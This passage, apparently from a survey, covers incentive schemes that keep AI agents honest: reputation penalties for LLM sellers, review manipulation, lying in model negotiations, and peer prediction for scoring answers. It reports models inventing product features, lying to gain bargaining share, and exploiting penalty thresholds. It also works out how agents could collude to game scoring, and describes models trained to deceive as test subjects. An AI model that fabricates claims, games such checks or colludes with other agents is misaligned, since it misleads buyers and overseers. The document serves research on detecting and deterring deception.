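Fabrication also won sales when the same four models acted as shoppers and chose between an honest listing and one with invented features. Three of them picked the dishonest listing at least 95% of the time. Gemma picked it 80% of the time when it had one invented feature and more often when it had several. The shoppers' choice was reasonable, because they couldn't check the claims and were told to judge by the listed attributes and price.

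### From complaints to a penalty

Let H be the share of a seller's buyers who are misled. In the simulation, it equals the share of the seller's added claims that are false, scaled down for sellers whose poor reputation attracts fewer buyers. The platform sees only the complaint rate

D = p<sub>det</sub>H + p<sub>false</sub>(1 − H) + ε

where p<sub>det</sub> is the chance that a misled buyer complains, p<sub>false</sub> is the chance that a satisfied buyer does, and ε is random variation.

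Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, displayed as 5r stars. After each round it becomes

r + ρ(1 − r) − P

and stays between 0 and 1. The middle term restores a fixed share of whatever reputation the seller has lost, so old complaints gradually fade. P is the penalty, which costs the seller future sales because fewer buyers choose a seller with a low rating.

The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, P = cD. But honest sellers get complaints too, so their reputation settles where recovery balances the penalty, at r = 1 − c·p<sub>false</sub>/ρ. If p<sub>false</sub> = 0.05, c = 1 and ρ = 0.1, an honest seller settles at 2.5 stars.

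Yang and colleagues propose this penalty instead, under the name CARP:

P = c(1 + λr)·max(0, D − τ)

The platform forgives complaints up to a rate τ, the tolerance band, and counts only those above it. The researchers set τ at about 0.075. They describe a p<sub>false</sub> of 0.20 as four times the usual value, which implies that the usual value is 0.05. An honest seller's complaint rate averages 0.05, which is within the band.

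The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely, so fewer misled buyers notice and complain. With λ at about 3.6, the factor rises from 1 for a seller with no stars to 4.6 for a seller with five, to offset a 4.6-fold drop in complaints from misled buyers. The platform cannot measure this drop because it never learns who was misled, so Yang and colleagues had to assume its size. The remaining number, c, sets the overall strength of the penalty.

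A platform that does not know p<sub>false</sub> can estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming they are honest. This works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which they might not be in a market full of sellers like the ones described above.

### One round for an honest seller and a liar

Suppose two sellers each have five stars. One is honest, while 60% of the other's added claims are false, and those false claims mislead 60% of its buyers. The paper does not give values for c or p<sub>det</sub>, so let c = 1 and suppose 20% of a five-star seller's misled buyers complain.

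| | Honest seller | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from misled buyers | 0 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Complaints from satisfied buyers | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| Complaint rate D | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Excess over the band | 0 | 0.065 |
| Penalty (4.6 × excess) | 0 | 0.299 |
| New rating | 5 stars | 3.5 stars |

Without the band, the honest seller would lose 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23 and fall to about 3.9 stars. Without the severity factor, the liar would lose only 0.065 and keep 4.7 stars.

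The severity factor does not fully remove the advantage of a good reputation. If 20% of a five-star seller's misled buyers complain, then 92% of a no-star seller's do. A no-star seller that misled 60% of its buyers would have a complaint rate of 0.572 and a penalty of 0.497, well above the 0.299 penalty for a five-star seller that misled the same share. The factor makes up for the drop in complaints, but the platform subtracts the band before multiplying, which removes a larger share of the five-star seller's complaint rate.

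The band also protects large sellers better than small ones. In about one round in eight, an honest seller with 100 buyers will receive eight or more complaints by chance. Eight complaints would lower its rating by only a tenth of a star. A seller with 1,000 buyers would almost never exceed the band.

### What the penalty did for honest sellers and buyers

Yang and colleagues compared their rule with several others. The table shows how much of its sales an honest seller kept under each.

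| Rule | Sales kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Flat penalty (c = 3) | 91% |
| Average that gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Alarm when excess complaints add up to a threshold | 96% |
| New rule without the tolerance band | 89% |
| New rule | 100% |

The researchers measured the overall result by adding the share of buyers misled into a purchase to the share of sales that honest sellers lost. The new rule had the lowest total with all four models, and they write that it closed most of the gap to a platform that knew the truth. They give this result only in words and on a logarithmic chart, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

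A low rating gives buyers some protection even if the seller keeps lying, because the seller makes fewer sales and so misleads fewer people. But the sellers in this comparison also received a note whenever their reputation fell, and the note affected their honesty more than the penalty did.

### A penalty that sellers did not connect with their lies

The researchers told sellers in their instructions that sales depended on reputation, but not that false claims would damage it. They ran four versions of a six-round market to see whether sellers would figure this out.

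| Version | Complaints lower reputation | Note to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Generic |
| C | Yes | Generic |
| D | Yes | Specific |

The specific note appeared after a seller's reputation fell. It attributed the loss to whatever the seller had changed in its last listing and told the seller to reverse that change. The generic note was the same length and appeared in the same rounds, but only asked the seller to review how it organised and worded its listings.

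The generic note alone changed fabrication by at most four percentage points. Adding the penalty made almost no further difference, so sellers losing reputation and sales fabricated about as much as sellers losing nothing. Only the specific note made a large difference. Fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower in version D than in version B for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two.

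Those figures are for a note that stayed in the seller's instructions after the first loss. When the note appeared only in the round after a loss, sellers went back to fabricating as soon as their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest rather than obedience, because the note never mentions honesty and sellers that lose nothing never receive it. But no version gave sellers the specific note without a penalty, so they may have been protecting their sales or simply obeying an order to undo their last change. Sending the same note to sellers whose reputation had not fallen would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

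Explaining the penalty in advance was not enough to stop fabrication. In another test, sellers read in their instructions every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. They often cited this link in their written reasoning, yet their fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% for sellers given the specific note. Again, the sellers given the note had more than the experience of loss to guide them, because the note also told them what to do.

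The deterrence condition assumes that an agent compares the expected penalty with the gain from lying. These sellers could see that their ratings had fallen, but they could not tell which claim had lowered them, because a listing contains many claims and rivals change their listings at the same time. Raising c for such a seller takes away more of its sales without making it more honest.

A platform could instead tell sellers what customers complained about. A complaint such as "The jacket leaked" identifies the false claim, whereas the researchers' note attributes the problem to the seller's latest change. If customers complained about an older lie just after a seller added a true attribute, a seller following the note would remove the true attribute. The penalty might also influence the seller's owner, who can see sales falling and change the seller's instructions or model. The simulation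 did not test this because it had no owners.

### The largest lie that escapes the penalty

A seller that understands the rule can lie just enough to stay within the band. Ignoring random variation, its complaint rate reaches τ = (1 + m)p<sub>false</sub>, where m is the margin above the normal rate, when

p<sub>det</sub>H + p<sub>false</sub>(1 − H) = (1 + m)p<sub>false</sub>

Solving for H gives the largest share of buyers it can mislead for free:

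H = m·p<sub>false</sub>/(p<sub>det</sub> − p<sub>false</sub>)

With p<sub>false</sub> = 0.05 and m = 0.5, this works out as follows.

| Misled buyers who complain | Buyers a seller can mislead without penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% | 100% |

As p<sub>det</sub> falls towards p<sub>false</sub>, each extra lie adds fewer complaints, so a seller can tell more lies and stay within the band. At 7.5%, a seller that misleads everyone has the same complaint rate as an honest seller having a slightly unlucky round. A harsher penalty has no effect here, because c and the severity factor both multiply zero. A narrower band would catch more liars but would also penalise more honest sellers by chance.

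Yang and colleagues report that the harm from this strategy is 2.3% under their standard settings, 8.8% if p<sub>det</sub> falls to 0.3 and 12.5% if p<sub>false</sub> rises to 0.20. The formula gives at least 2.6% in the standard case and 10% when p<sub>det</sub> is 0.3. It matches the reported 12.5% when p<sub>false</sub> is 0.20, if every misled buyer complains. A band of 0.072 would reproduce the two lower figures but would reduce the formula's 12.5% to 11%. These gaps are small and may arise because Yang and colleagues measured misled purchases instead of false claims.

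A larger problem is that the reported 2.3% is correct only if almost every misled buyer complains. The value of λ implies that misled buyers complain 4.6 times less often about five-star sellers than about no-star sellers, so at most 1/4.6, or about 22%, of a five-star seller's misled buyers complain. At that rate, a five-star seller can mislead about 15% of its buyers without penalty, more than six times the reported share. If only 30% of a no-star seller's misled buyers complain, the rate for a five-star seller is 6.5%, which is below the band, so the seller could mislead every buyer and keep all five stars.

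The models did not exploit the band this well. The researchers told some sellers that the platform forgave a small rate of complaints, without saying how small, and instructed them to stay just below it. These sellers overshot, fabricating 47% to 77% of their added claims, and the new rule punished them. They still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, far more than a seller within the band would have. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones might manage to stay just below the limit.

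### Starting again under a new name

A seller with a ruined rating can open a new account. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) analyses this problem in a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, and everyone cooperates except by mistake. But if players can change names at will, a cheat can earn 2 and return as a newcomer.

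The players can prevent anyone from gaining by cheating and then changing names if they treat all newcomers badly. Newcomers cooperate while established players usually defect against them, and this happens to honest newcomers as well as to cheaters who return under new names. If players stay ten rounds on average, this treatment reduces average earnings by about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes.

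In the complaint-based marketplace, the dues would be a low starting reputation. If newcomers start with one star and ρ = 0.1, an honest seller needs 14 rounds to reach four stars. Starting them with three stars would shorten that climb, but any seller that fell below three would then gain by opening a new account.

An entry fee would let players trust newcomers from the start, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which a unit of money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Someone who stays for ten rounds of cooperation earns 10, so a poor player will pay at most 10 to join. A player gains 1 by cheating once, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter a rich player.

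They prefer to give each person one name per marketplace, for life. An intermediary would check that the person had not already received one, then use a cryptographic technique to sign the new name without seeing it. The person's record would be permanent, but their real identity would stay private. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly proposes tying each software agent to a verified person, so that others could see when several agents belonged to the same person.

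A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more money to a seller with a long, clean record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can run off with part of this money and start again. Suppose the agent can take half of what it handles, earns a 10% fee if honest, and pays 10 to start again. An agent handling 20 would take 10 and spend it all on starting again, so it does better to earn its fee of 2. An agent handling 100 would take 50 and have 40 left after starting again, compared with a fee of 10. It has reason to stay honest only if its old reputation is worth more than 30 in future business.

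A deposit that grows with the amount handled counters the temptation to cheat. If the agent handling 100 also forfeits a deposit of 35 when it cheats, it is left with 5 and would have earned more by being honest, even in the short run. But a deposit ties up honest agents' money, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this can make those agents put less effort into their work.

### Planted complaints and friendly customers

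The complaint penalty relies on complaints coming from real customers whose only motive is to report a bad purchase. A competitor could buy from an honest seller and complain falsely. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, treats buyers who deliberately leave bad feedback for honest agents as a threat to its design.

In the example with five-star sellers, an honest seller goes over the band if only 2.7% of its buyers complain falsely. If 10% do, its complaint rate is 0.145 and its rating falls to 3.4 stars, slightly worse than the result for the seller that misled 60% of its buyers. The severity factor adds to the damage because it multiplies every excess complaint against a five-star seller by 4.6, whether the complaint is genuine or not.

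A lying seller can hide by having friendly customers make fake purchases and not complain. If its complaint rate is 0.14, it needs about 87 fake purchases for every 100 real ones to get back within the band. Two sellers could make these purchases from each other and return the money.

Sellers could also raise the band if the platform estimates p<sub>false</sub> from complaint rates. If every seller lies enough to have a complaint rate of 0.14, the platform will treat 0.14 as normal, forgive rates up to 0.21 and penalise nobody. Sellers that run on the same model might do this without agreeing to. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work.

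*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad manipulation can get when feedback is almost free. It studies ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents that runs on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it without proving they have used it. By May 2026, the three blockchains in the study held more than 150,000 ratings, and on each one, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or task.

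The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to groups of fake identities under common control. On two of the three blockchains, removing these reviewers' ratings left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no ratings.

Submitting a rating typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, and the system accepts enormous numbers as ratings. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would not solve the problem, because one perfect score can raise the typical agent's average to 90. Using the median would help, since an attacker would then need to control about half of the ratings. The system's designers warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect users to choose which reviewers to count, but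 Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to help users choose did not yet exist.

Accepting feedback only from paying customers makes an attack more expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rates providers by payments alone. A provider's rating depends on chains of payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts, so fake accounts that pay only one another gain nothing. In tests with simulated attackers and the payment histories of 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. Manipulation was about 23 times harder than with the standard method, which recommends what similar customers bought.

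### What lying earns in a negotiation

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much 13 language models gained by lying when they negotiated with one another in exercises adapted from business-school courses. The estimate covers 3,270 deals over job offers and patent licences. For each deal, the paper calculates how much better off the two sides were together than without a deal, and what share of this joint gain each side got.

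Another model counted lies by comparing the negotiators' statements with their private instructions. On average, a side that told one more lie per message than its counterpart got a share of the joint gain that was 3.23 percentage points larger. A typical difference in lying, one standard deviation, went with a share 1.86 points larger, or $1,860 of a $100,000 joint gain. The comparison accounts for differences between models and scenarios, but it is still a correlation. It includes only deals that benefited both sides, so it leaves out any losses from lies that caused talks to fail.

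Reputation scores showed the opposite pattern. A side whose score was one standard deviation further above its counterpart's got 1.77 points less. A judging model assigned these scores after reading the finished negotiation, based on qualities such as integrity and collaboration. The other side never saw them and had no later deals in which to act on them. Negotiators who concede more probably just seem more pleasant to deal with, and the result doesn't show what a good record would earn in future business.

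The lie counts are also uncertain. Counts from eight judging models agreed only weakly (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), although those from the model Zhu and colleagues chose matched human counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.755.

Several models lied much more when only a price was at stake. o4-mini-high told 0.06 lies per message in the job and licence negotiations and 0.47 when haggling over a contractor's quote, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 0.23 and 0.50. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival offers. But Gemini 3 Pro lied less when haggling, with 0.24 lies per message compared with 0.48 in the job and licence negotiations, so the type of negotiation doesn't fully explain how often models lie.

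## Scoring answers by how well they predict other agents' answers

Many reports can't be checked against a known answer or a later event. A funder can't look up whether a reviewer gave an honest opinion of a proposal, and a client who needs a model to analyze a thousand contracts can't check the analysis themselves. But if several agents have studied the same thing, the client can compare their answers. Peer prediction rewards each agent according to how well its answer helps predict another agent's answer.

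Simply paying agents to agree doesn't work. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, illustrate this with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good products satisfy 85% of buyers and bad ones satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. A dissatisfied buyer who is paid for agreeing with the next one will therefore claim to be satisfied.

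In this method, buyers report only their own experience, and the system uses each report to predict the next buyer's. It gives the next buyer a 54% chance of reporting satisfaction if the first buyer reports being dissatisfied, and a 71% chance if the first buyer reports being satisfied. The first buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability the system had given to the next buyer's actual report. A dissatisfied buyer scores −0.69 on average by being honest and −0.75 by lying.

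The logarithmic rule is one of several scoring rules that give a forecast its highest average score when it matches what the forecaster believes. An honest report makes the system's forecast match the buyer's own, so the buyer can expect the best score by reporting honestly, even though the next buyer will probably disagree.

### A two-answer example

A common variant subtracts the score that the system would have achieved without the agent's report:

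score = log P(peer's report | my report) − log P(peer's report)

An answer that doesn't help predict the peer's answer now earns zero. The second term doesn't depend on what I report, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best for me.

Say that two agents inspect the same program and each reports "safe" or "unsafe". Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and there is a 0.8 chance that my peer saw what I saw. If our reports match, I earn ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If they differ, I earn ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. When my peer is honest, my average score is

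- 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 if I am honest too
- 0.2 × 0.47 − 0.8 × 0.92 = −0.64 if I lie.

These numbers fit the deterrence condition, (p − q)F ≥ g. A lie contradicts an honest peer's report 80% of the time and an honest report does so 20% of the time, so p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. F is the difference between the two scores, converted into money. If g, the agent's gain from lying, is 10, then F must be at least 10/0.6, or about 16.7, which means paying about 12 per point. An honest agent then loses 11 on one report in five and earns 5.6 on each of the others, for an average gain of 2.3 per report. Miller and colleagues similarly propose raising the stakes to outweigh a rater's outside interests, such as friendship with a restaurant's owner.

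The method works only if an agent's observation helps predict its peer's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a peer-prediction scheme that failed this condition. Language-model agents had designed it to make teachers grade honestly, but the statistic used to score each teacher was independent of what that teacher had observed. A teacher who gave everyone the same grade would have done at least as well as an honest one. A reviewing agent noticed the flaw and rejected the scheme.

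### What "incentive compatible" guarantees

Peer prediction is incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is each agent's best choice when the others are honest. In the example, an agent that lies alone loses 0.83 per report. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that change their behaviour together.

| What the agents do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.19 |
| One agent lies and the others are honest | −0.64 for the liar |
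| Everyone always says "safe" | 0 |
| Everyone says "safe" for "unsafe" and the reverse | 0.19 |

If every agent always says "safe", a scoring system that has learned this can predict the next answer perfectly without using another agent's answer, so that answer scores zero. If every agent swaps the two answers, reporting the opposite of what it saw, every match and mismatch stays the same, so the agents score as well as they would by answering honestly. A system with access only to the answers can't detect the swap.

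The payoff in the third row is zero only if the system's probabilities reflect how the agents actually report. If it still uses the original probabilities, which assume honest reports, agents that always say "safe" match every time and earn 0.47 each, more than twice what they would earn by reporting honestly. Miller and colleagues' method has this weakness because it calculates its probabilities by assuming that raters are honest. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest payoff under such methods.

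### What people did when paid this way

Agents that can't talk to one another might still settle on honesty because it is the obvious thing to do. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this online with almost 2,000 people in *Trick or Treat*. Players imagined they were children visiting the same house on Halloween. The house was one of two kinds, which gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time and gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received a sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid players by comparing their claims. They played 20 or 30 rounds without communicating, but could see a summary of past claims. The instructions presented false claims as perfectly acceptable.

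The researchers tried four payment rules. Under the first two, players earned most by matching one other player. The last two compared each player with three others and were designed to make uniform answers unstable or badly paid.

| Payment rule | Games that settled on a coordinated answer | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and M&M's pay best | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
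| Matching pays equally for both sweets | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Uniform answers are unstable | Under 5% | None |
| Uniform answers pay 0.15 and honesty pays 0.50 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules prevented coordination but did not make players honest. Only 16% to 20% of players were honest in every round, and more than half of the players under the third rule answered more or less at random. By contrast, two-thirds of players who received a flat 0.90 per round were honest in every round.

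Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm where honesty is little harder than strategic behaviour. But the players on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying, and they played alone. An agent that profits from a false report has a reason to lie even under flat pay, so the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction would do harm with such agents.

### Comparing answers across several questions

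Multi-task scoring removes the reward for giving the same answer to every question by asking each agent many questions of the same kind. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains a version called correlated agreement. An agent gains a point if its answer about a program matches a peer's answer about the same program, and loses a point if its answer matches the peer's answer about a different program.

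Honest agents in the two-answer example match 80% of the time on the same program and 50% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A lone liar averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Agents that always say "safe" match every time in both cases, so they average 1 − 1 = 0. If all agents swap the two answers, however, they still average 0.3. The scoring doesn't require knowing in advance how common each answer is, because the comparison with other programs corrects for it.

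### Small models that score larger ones

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models' written answers, which usually run to several hundred words. There are too many possible answers to list their probabilities in a table, so a separate language model, called the expert, estimates them. The models under evaluation take turns as source and target. The expert estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is the second log probability minus the first. The expert also sees both models' answers to three earlier questions, to help it learn how their answers are related.

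In one illustration from the paper, a source's answer to a question about the law of evidence lowers the log probability of another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the source loses 16.4 points. The expert only has to predict text to calculate this, so it needs no legal knowledge.

#### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average score. The proof uses the fact that altering an answer can't increase the information it contains about someone else's answer. Other equilibria can still tie with honesty, as swapping does. The theorem considers only agents that base their reports on their own private answers, so it doesn't cover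 other ways of coordinating.

Models with different training will not start with the same beliefs, so the second theorem drops that assumption. It supposes instead that their beliefs are independent draws from the same population. It also needs two limits. I<sub>0</sub> bounds how strongly one agent's answer can be related to another's, and L<sub>0</sub> bounds how far agents can disagree about the probability of an answer. Let |A| be the number of possible answers. If the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

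(16(I<sub>0</sub> + L<sub>0</sub>)/ε) × log((I<sub>0</sub> + L<sub>0</sub>)/ε + |A|/δ)

then, with probability 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε on average by being the only one to deviate from honesty.

These numbers can be very large. With I<sub>0</sub> = L<sub>0</sub> = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and two possible answers, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and as many experts. If answers can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may also work, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number. But the experiments used at most 16 participants, too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply, so the evidence for small groups has to come from the experimental results.

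#### Repairing a corrupted model

Qiu and colleagues damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it without correct answers, which they used only to measure the result. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. An expert with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers trained the damaged model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

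Before deceptive training, the model was right 50.80% of the time. The table shows the results after three amounts of that training. The accuracies printed on the paper's chart have no scorer label, but they are presumably for peer prediction, which did best.

| Deceptive training | Accuracy after damage | Best accuracy after repair | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.10% | 47.91% | 62% |
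| 5,000 steps | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

The researchers also had judging models rate each answer directly, and trained the damaged model on those ratings instead. This restored less accuracy than peer prediction, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the peer-prediction expert. However, three of the four copies answered honestly, so the repair had an honest majority to draw on.

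#### Judges facing much larger liars

In a second set of tests, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Judges rating answers from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

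Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the problem alone learns little from an informant, but one who can't must rely on what the informant says, so honesty helps a great deal and deception does great damage.

How well this method deters lying depends heavily on the choice of expert. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert and two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80.4% of questions. If the system penalised whichever copy scored lower, a penalty of about 1.6 times the gain from lying would deter it. When Mistral-7B scored two copies of itself, the honest copy scored higher on only 53.1% of questions, so the penalty would have to be 16 times the gain. In one pairing of a 3-billion-parameter expert with 7-billion-parameter participants, the honest copy scored higher on only 44.3%, and no penalty on the lower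 scorer would have deterred lying.

Peer prediction with a small expert isn't always better than a strong judge. In a separate test of how well scores correlated with correctness, the best peer-prediction expert had half a billion parameters and reached a correlation of 0.19, while a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction's correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so the method still requires some known answers.

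Results also varied by subject. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best in subjects where there are often other ways to check answers.

#### When the liars are in the majority

The paper also includes groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when they were a minority, but better when they made up half the group or more. With a smaller expert, honest models still scored better in an evenly split group, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive models were following the same instructions and had not agreed on a strategy.

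Most of these tests used models that lied on instruction. The researchers also tested MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people while being trained to win their approval, and again found that peer prediction did better when the expert was much smaller than the participants.

### Bonuses and rankings

The theorems are about average scores, which is enough if an agent's reward rises in proportion to its score. A bonus for scoring above a threshold makes the reward no longer proportional, and training that uses only the best and worst answers, as in the repair experiment, can do the same.

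Zhang and colleagues show that a rule that pays more for matching on a rare answer can reward dishonesty when only the top payment counts towards a bonus. Suppose 10% of products are faulty, and when an inspector sees a fault, there is an 80% chance that a peer sees it too. A match on "faulty" pays 1/0.1 = 10 and a match on "sound" pays 1/0.9 = 1.11. An honest inspector earns 1.78 on average, while one who always says "faulty" earns 1. But the honest inspector gets the top payment of 10 only 8% of the time, while the dishonest one gets it 10% of the time, so calling every product faulty gives a better chance of the bonus.

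A stricter proposed standard, stochastic dominance, requires an honest agent to be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then the best choice for any agent that prefers higher scores, however its reward depends on its score, provided that its peer is honest.

One way to meet this standard is to turn the score into a lottery for a fixed prize, which Miller and colleagues had suggested for raters who dislike risk. In the example, a score of 10 would always win and a score of 0 would never win. The honest inspector would have a 17.8% chance of winning, compared with 10% for the dishonest one. The drawback is that a careful inspector will often win nothing. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each reduces the role of luck but doesn't eliminate it.

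Zhang and colleagues' own method, enforced agreement, is designed for questions with two possible answers. The system sets a quota for each answer, such as half "safe" and half "unsafe". If an agent says "safe" too often, the system changes randomly chosen "safe" answers to "unsafe" until the quota is met, then rewards answers that match another agent's. An agent gains nothing by favouring the more common answer, because the system removes the excess. In their simulations with two possible answers, the method's scores usually responded better to an agent's effort than those of other methods meeting the same standard. With three or more possible answers, honesty still gives the best average score, but not always the best chance of reaching a given score threshold.

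### Agreement without the truth

Under multi-task scoring, agents gain nothing by giving the same answer every time, but they can still gain by coordinating on something that varies from question to question. Suppose that, without opening the program, they all say "safe" when its name has an even number of letters. They match every time on the same program and half the time on different ones, so correlated agreement gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for honesty. Once the expert learns the pattern, the logarithmic score gives them ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 instead of 0.19.

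*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) addresses the related problem of designing a score that resists tampering. A language model acts as the overseer, judging whether two responses have the same source, as two summaries of one document do. Some pairs do share a source, while others are shuffled so that their sources differ. The score is the share of real pairs the overseer recognises minus the share of shuffled pairs it wrongly accepts. In the two-answer example, an overseer that accepts pairs whose answers match would give honest agents 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the same score as correlated agreement.

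This score estimates total variation, a measure of shared information that can't exceed 1. The more familiar Shannon information, on which the logarithmic score is based, has no upper limit. Robertson and Koyejo prove that an overseer who makes no assumptions about the responses may need exponentially more samples to be confident of each additional unit of Shannon information. When they tampered with responses to make them artificially uniform, their score separated faithful from problematic responses with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judges that rated quality fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

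An agent can't raise this score by altering only its own response, because doing so can only lose information. But agents can raise it by adding the same irrelevant material to all their responses, as Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge. In an extreme case, they could all count the letters in a program's name.

Models with the same training data may agree, without trying to, for reasons unrelated to the truth. If they all learned the same false claim from the same website, they will sincerely repeat it and match one another every time. Using one copy of an agent as a witness for another has the same weakness. Peer prediction can at best make such models report what they believe, which here is false. A model that notices the mistake and reports it scores worst. If the expert is certain that all the models will agree, a dissenting answer makes it certain that the others will give that answer too.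 When they don't, the dissenter's logarithmic score falls without limit. Miller and colleagues discuss two other scoring rules that limit how far the score can fall, but the dissenter still scores lower than the rest.

To check whether their method merely rewarded similarity, Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with models from three families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They again found that small experts could distinguish the honest participants from the deceptive ones. But models from different families can be trained on the same websites, and the test compared truthful answers with deliberate lies, not with mistakes that all the models shared. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* also relies on variety, using several different base models to evaluate another model's answers.

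Shared errors are especially problematic when models are trained to agree. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have several models answer in turn and train them towards a combined final answer. They find that the combined answer is often more reliable than the individual ones. But when all the models make the same error, the combined answer will be wrong too, and training will reinforce the error.

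### When one agent knows better

Miller and colleagues' dissatisfied buyer could report a minority experience honestly because the system's forecast took account of it. But an agent that knows why its peers are mistaken can score worse by being honest. Suppose I inspect a program and see nothing wrong, as my peer probably did, but I also have a document proving that it contains a hidden flaw. My peer still has an 80% chance of saying "safe", so I would earn 0.19 on average by saying "safe" and −0.64 by saying "unsafe". Telling the truth would lower my average score by as much as a lone lie would lower anyone else's.

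Miller and colleagues describe a milder version on a review panel. An economist who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal may report that guess instead of a personal opinion. They suggest asking each reviewer for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view, so that reviewers can report the extra knowledge without mixing it into their own opinion. This helps only if the designer can anticipate what the agents might know.

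In a talk about their work, Qiu and colleagues say that an agent has no incentive to report information if it knows that no other agent has it. They propose using a group so large and varied that no agent can be sure it is the only one with the information. They propose the same remedy for collusion, but say they are not satisfied with it in either case.

The talk opens with a puzzle to which many people may give the same wrong answer. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is 4 because going round the circle adds an extra turn. The examiners who set the problem for an American university entrance test in 1982 also got it wrong.

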